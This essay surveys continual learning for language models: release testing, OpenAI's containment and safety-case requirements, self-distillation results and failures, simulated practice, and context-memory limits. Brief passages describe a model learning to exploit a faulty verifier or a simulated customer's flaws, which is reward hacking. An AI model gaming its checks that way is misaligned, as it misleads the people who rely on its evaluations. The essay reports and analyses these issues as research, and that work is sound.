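A developer who changes a model's weights can no longer rely on tests of the earlier version. Cursor therefore runs its tests before every release, and *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a similar routine for robots. The robot records its successes, its failures and the times a person had to take over. The developer trains a new version offline, checks it on new and old tasks and against safety limits, and releases it only if it passes.

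These tests find common problems more easily than rare ones. If a harmful behaviour appears in one session in 10,000, a test of 1,000 sessions will miss it 90% of the time. Frequent updates also let small losses build up quickly. At one update every five hours, a loss of 0.1 points per update would add up to 10 points in three weeks. Comparing every version with the same early one would reveal the decline.

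Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed models are not a safer choice, because they degrade as the world changes. That is a good argument for updating models, but it doesn't show that automatic updates are safer than occasional retraining with thorough tests. Behdin and colleagues also recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case the updated one malfunctions. They quote Lyft's team as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

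The requirements are becoming stricter for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to revise its safety reports when further training changes a model's capabilities, and to consider updating them at least every six months. On Composer's schedule, a developer could produce nearly 900 versions in six months. Most would differ only slightly from the one before, so the developer would need a rule for when accumulated changes require a full evaluation.

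In October, after a series of incidents, OpenAI also cut off internet access during frontier model training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By then it had resumed reinforcement learning with tighter security, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* made containment in isolated environments the first layer of protection, then close monitoring when staff use a model and further safeguards when the public does.

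A ban on live internet access during training prevents a frontier model from practising on live websites while its weights are changing. The model has to practise on imitations instead, or learn from what released versions have already done. The ban doesn't necessarily rule out a loop like Cursor's, in which a released model does the work and the developer trains on the records afterwards.

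## Learning more from little real experience

A company with only a few hundred real attempts needs to learn more from each one than whether it passed or failed. One option is self-distillation, which trains the model on the content of the feedback. Another is to use the real attempts to build a simulation in which the model can make many more. A third is to leave the weights unchanged and keep the experience in the model's context.

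### How a model can teach itself

Models often do better at a task when given an error message or a worked example, but the improvement normally disappears once that text is no longer in the context. Self-distillation moves the improvement into the weights by using the same model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the task, while the teacher's also includes extra information, such as feedback or a demonstration.

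*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the student writes one. The user then asks it to leave out n. With this comment in its prompt, the teacher gives each token of the student's function a new probability, without writing a new function. Most of the probabilities hardly change, but they fall for the part that makes the range end at n.

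Each token's score is

log π(token | task, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(token | task, earlier tokens)

where π is the model's probability. On-policy distillation from another model uses the same kind of score, but here nobody has to supply a stronger model. Over a whole attempt, training minimises

L = E[ log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, c) ]

where x is the task, y is an attempt by the student and c is the extra information. This is the reverse KL divergence between the student and the teacher. The trainer treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update, because otherwise the teacher could move towards the student and learn to ignore the feedback.

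Unlike GRPO, self-distillation doesn't need a group of attempts, because it compares two sets of probabilities for the same attempt. But it can teach only what the model works out when given the extra information. If the feedback is wrong, or the model misunderstands it, the student learns the mistake.

### Learning from demonstrations

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used expert demonstrations as the extra information. The teacher sees an example response in its prompt and then writes its own. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without demonstrations and for 100% when given a demonstration for each request. The perfect score is not surprising, because the demonstrations contained the right choice, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning valid in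 all of them.

The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model. Its KL divergence from that model was 0.98 bits, compared with 1.82 bits for a model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. A smaller divergence should mean less forgetting, according to the rule in *RL's Razor*, which shares some authors with this paper.

The training results are consistent with this. On chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning, self-distillation led to higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning, with little loss on six general benchmarks. A model that learned the three skills in turn through self-distillation kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved on to the next.

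Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model new facts, from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. The training set of questions and answers about these articles was about five times as long. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year:

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
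| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation came close to the result of having the right article at hand, without needing anyone to find the article for each question.

Self-distillation can also work with demonstrations that contain only final answers. With such data, it raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model Olmo's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 23.5%, apparently because the short demonstrations taught the model to reason less.

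Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-parameter one. It also needed about 2.5 times as much compute as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student sometimes copied phrases like "Based on the text" when it had no text, though leaving the first few tokens out of the training mostly fixed this. It was also difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length.

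Expert demonstrations are scarce in many jobs. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy demonstrations and ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Learning from feedback

Hübotter and colleagues rely on feedback instead. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), puts error messages in the teacher's prompt. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the prompt also includes that solution.

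An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 131 competitive programming problems improved from 27.9% to 48.8% accuracy. Training with GRPO reached 41.2%, a level the first model matched with a quarter of the attempts. The test used the same problems, with half of the test cases held back during training. The result is therefore better evidence of how fast the model learned these problems than of how well it would do on others.

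After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both. SDPO can also work with only a pass/fail reward, by using successful attempts as examples for the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, it averaged about 70% this way, compared with 67% for GRPO, and did better in seven of ten comparisons. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

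A model can start to learn from error messages before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine problems, each of which the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. They used SDPO to train a separate copy of the model on each problem. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for independent attempts by the original model and 36% for a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in context.

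These are still large numbers of attempts. One problem that only SDPO solved took 321 attempts, each followed by an immediate error message. A supplier who has refused an offer won't provide that much feedback.

### When self-distillation damages a model

A model at work would learn one thing after another, and this can go badly wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on four fields in turn. They compared GRPO with SDPO, using either a fixed teacher or one whose weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each update. Average accuracy on ten tests was:

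| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher | SDPO, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Mathematics | 64.5% | 64.3% | 60.6% |
| Science | 66.9% | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Tool use | 69.1% | 59.0% | below 0.1% |
| Programming | 69.9% | 52.6% | below 0.1% |

With the fixed teacher, SDPO learned faster at first. It reached 56.4% on AIME problems after the mathematics round, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But that score fell to 34.4% after later rounds, and accuracy on tool use fell from 48.9% before training to 9.9% at the end.

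The model with the moving teacher collapsed into endlessly repeating the command that draws a box around a final answer. The mathematics and science tasks had required this box, but the tool tasks didn't. Whenever the student wrote the command, the teacher, whose weights came from earlier versions of the student, gave it a high probability, so training made the command more likely in both student and teacher. Excluding a random 75% of tokens from training reduced the damage, but average accuracy after the tool-use round was still only 23.5%.

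Training on fresh attempts didn't prevent this, because the target also matters. The model in the earlier example used algebra in 50% of its attempts, geometry in 20% and trial and error in 10%, and the smallest change that gave it a perfect pass rate had a KL divergence of 0.32 bits. A teacher that has just seen an algebraic solution might use algebra 90% of the time, geometry 8% and trial and error 2%. Matching that teacher also gives a perfect pass rate, but the divergence is 0.61 bits. Wang and colleagues prove that matching the teacher always requires at least as much change as the smallest change that gives the same pass rate, and usually requires more.

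These results seem to contradict the two earlier papers, but the experiments differed in several ways:

- **Number of rounds.** Hübotter and colleagues tested forgetting after only one round of training. The average on other tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. In *Denser ≠ Better*, SDPO with a fixed teacher also matched GRPO until the third round, when the answer format changed.
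- **The teacher's weights.** Hübotter and colleagues moved the teacher only 1% of the way at each update, and training failed when the teacher always had the student's latest weights. After mathematics training in *Denser ≠ Better*, a teacher updated every ten steps and fixed in between gave an average of 72.9% on five tests. A permanently fixed teacher gave 71.9% and one moving 5% per update gave 65.3%.
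- **The extra information.** Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations, while Wang and colleagues used the model's own correct solutions and did not test the demonstration method. Their results therefore don't overturn the success with three skills in turn.
- **The learning rate.** Wang and colleagues set it ten times as high for SDPO as for GRPO, following Hübotter and colleagues. Some of the extra forgetting may come from this difference.

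Model size could be another factor, since self-distillation works poorly on small models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model also got worse at mathematics when it was trained on mathematics with SDPO.

Patel expects self-distillation to suit learning on the job because, like reinforcement learning, it should change the model only as much as necessary (*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*). *Denser ≠ Better* is evidence against this for at least one version of the method. Patel also notes that if the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, so the teacher's scores for the later tokens are of little use. One possible remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

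### Practice in a simulation

EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games, is an early example of getting more practice from the same real experience. It learns to predict how a game responds to its actions, then uses those predictions to simulate future play. Patel writes that after two hours of practice on an unfamiliar game, EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice with the same practice. But in those two hours it would make about 100,000 decisions and, at 50 simulated steps for each, also get 5 million steps of simulated play. Whether it learns more efficiently than a person depends on whether those simulated steps count as experience.

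Patel suggests that language models could do something similar, which he calls dreaming. A model would write practice environments based on what it had seen of one user's work, then use a lot of compute to train in them. He describes this as much more speculative than self-distillation, because an office is far harder to simulate than a game. An Atari game has fixed rules and a score, so two hours of play can also reveal most of what matters.

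Parts of this already exist. Coding agents built the imitation applications in *CUA-Gym*, and Cursor trains Composer in simulated coding sessions. Those environments represent widely used software, but a dreaming model would have to reproduce one customer's systems and the people who use them.

The simulation wouldn't need to reproduce everything in equal detail. In Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect discuss which parts of a system to simulate fully and which to replace with simple stand-ins. For an agent that buys supplies, a fixed price list could replace the catalogue, but the supplier's reactions need to be simulated fully because the agent has to learn how to respond to them.

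But a few real attempts reveal little about how the supplier will react. Suppose a supplier has refused an offer of $40,000. A simulated supplier who would accept $41,000 fits that evidence, and so does one who would refuse anything below $60,000. A million simulated negotiations can't show which is right, because the simulated replies contain no new information about the real supplier. If the simulated supplier accepts $41,000 but the real one would refuse it, practice will teach the model to offer that amount with confidence. Practising with many different simulated suppliers would be safer, because the model would learn to find out what a supplier wants before making its offer.

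Errors also build up over a long simulation, as they do over a long job. The model can also learn to exploit a simulated customer's flaws, as it would exploit a faulty verifier. For example, if the customer always gives in at the third request, the model will learn to ask three times.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls relying on synthetic data "a big mistake". He argues that any simulation is tiny compared with the world and can't supply what is in other people's minds, which is often what matters. The interviewer objects that some newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replies that this takes a large team of engineers to keep comparing the simulation with real driving and correcting it, which few tasks would justify.

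Yet they accept simulations that an agent builds from its own experience and corrects when predictions fail. This is close to Patel's proposal, as long as real results keep improving the simulation. It would also make better use of each real task, because the agent can check the simulation against every customer reply, whether or not the task succeeds.

### Keeping experience in context

A model can follow an instruction in its context after seeing it once. Learning from context also doesn't cause forgetting, since the weights don't change, and a company can delete a wrong note without retraining the model. Patel describes an optimistic view, which he doesn't share, that updating the weights might be unnecessary if a context window could hold six months of work. The argument is that models are getting better at learning within a session, and that people often need six months in a job before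 they are productive.

The main obstacle is memory. To avoid processing the whole context again for every new token, a model stores a set of numbers for each earlier token, called the KV cache. Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. For each token it stores two vectors of 128 numbers, a key and a value, in each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that is

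80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

or 320 KB per token. A million tokens take up about 328 gigabytes, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed for the model's weights. If a long task produces a million tokens, as Ord guesses, the cache for a hundred tasks would be about 33 terabytes for a single user.

Weights are much more compact than the cache. The smallest adapter in Schulman's experiments was about 6 megabytes, the size of the cache for only about 46 tokens in the same 8-billion-parameter model. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B stores 35 million times as much data per token in context as in its weights after training (320 KB compared with 0.075 bits). This ratio measures storage rather than learning, because much of the cached data may never be useful. Patel thinks compression is an advantage in itself, since people learn a job by keeping a few insights rather than remembering every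 day in full.

Storing text instead of the cache takes a few bytes per token, and the model can load only the parts it needs. This worked well in the experiment with the articles about disasters, where the right article was always available. Finding the right text is harder when the model doesn't know which old record matters, or when the lesson is spread over hundreds of them. Developers are also working on compressing the cache and making each token attend to only part of the context.

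Written notes can preserve some lessons more compactly. *Learning on the Job* found that notes can help even a model that didn't write them. But Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone through a series of students who each try the instrument once, then leave written advice for the next, who has never played. The comparison seems to fit a skill like negotiating better than a fact like where a company keeps its files.

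In the experiment on nine hard programming problems, self-distillation worked better than keeping the feedback in context. The conversations filled the context window after about 1,000 attempts on average, and the oldest feedback then had to be dropped. A model with a longer context window would have lost less feedback, so the comparison doesn't show whether self-distillation would also work better for larger models.

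### Whether a model with fixed weights can keep learning

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks more context won't be enough. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he considers a program that learns an Atari game from scratch over a million updates to its weights. A second model is trained to imitate the program, and then the second model's weights are fixed. To keep imitating the program as it improves, the second model would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight updates using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. By the same reasoning, training a language model on text by people who kept learning doesn't give it their ability to learn.

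Byrnes also proposes an experiment that he says nobody has carried out. Researchers would train a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. He reasons that understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and a model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one concept on another. For each new token, it starts again from the first layer with the same weights.

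One commenter replied that a model can get around the limit on layers by writing down what it has worked out, so that later steps can start from that explanation. The cache could then do much the same job as updated weights, and reinforcement learning might train the model to write explanations it can use well. Byrnes answered that these explanations are just more textbook material, equally unintelligible to a model that lacks the concepts. The commenter agreed that the models of the time were bad at this kind of learning but thought further scaling might fix it.

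Another reply was that the limit comes from the transformer design of today's language models, not from imitation. However a transformer is trained, the number of learning steps it can carry out in one pass grows at most in proportion to its number of layers. A model that carried its internal state from one token to the next might escape this limit.

Some researchers claim that models can learn how to learn, which is called meta-learning. A commenter cited a paper in which an agent trained on another agent's learning history and then adapted to new tasks without changing its weights. Byrnes suggested testing such claims by cutting off the training history before the agent being imitated has finished improving, then checking whether the imitator keeps improving past that point. The commenter pointed to a graph that seemed to show this but later agreed that it didn't. The paper didn't report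 the test, so it remains an open question whether a model would pass.

Byrnes's argument matters most for work that requires new concepts. Most of what an employee learns in a new job, such as who approves a purchase or which customers pay late, uses concepts that a language model already has. A commenter similarly argued that many improvements in AI research may need little new theory. Byrnes's supporting observations are about the models available when he wrote, and models have since become much better at mathematics.

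The argument is about fixed weights, so it doesn't rule out self-distillation. Byrnes separately predicts that language models can't come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help. When a commenter cited a successful mathematics system, Byrnes replied that it relied on the proof checker Lean to determine what was true, but he acknowledged that it remained to be seen whether his prediction would hold.

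### Learning all the time

Sutton and Javed go further and want agents to learn from everything they do. They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet.

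He accepts that Cursor's models learn continually, but considers the method inefficient. A user who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others whose data go into the same update. Updating on one user's example alone would avoid this, but with current algorithms it damages what the model already knows.

Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". His proposal has two parts. The first is to give every weight its own learning rate, which the system also learns, so that a new example would change the relevant weights and hardly move the rest. The second is continual backpropagation, which adds new random units and worked in Dohare and colleagues' small networks.

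Javed says developers would have to train a new language model from the start to use the new algorithms, so that it could learn its learning rates along with everything else. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to try this, and Sutton hopes for results within a couple of years.

Patel's forecast for the end of 2027 relies less on new algorithms. In his scenario, a model works with a user for a week, keeping everything in context. If the user gives it a thumbs-up, the developer trains what it learned into the weights through self-distillation, dreaming or both. But a single thumbs-up covers a week of decisions, and self-distillation would copy the bad habits from that week along with the good ones.
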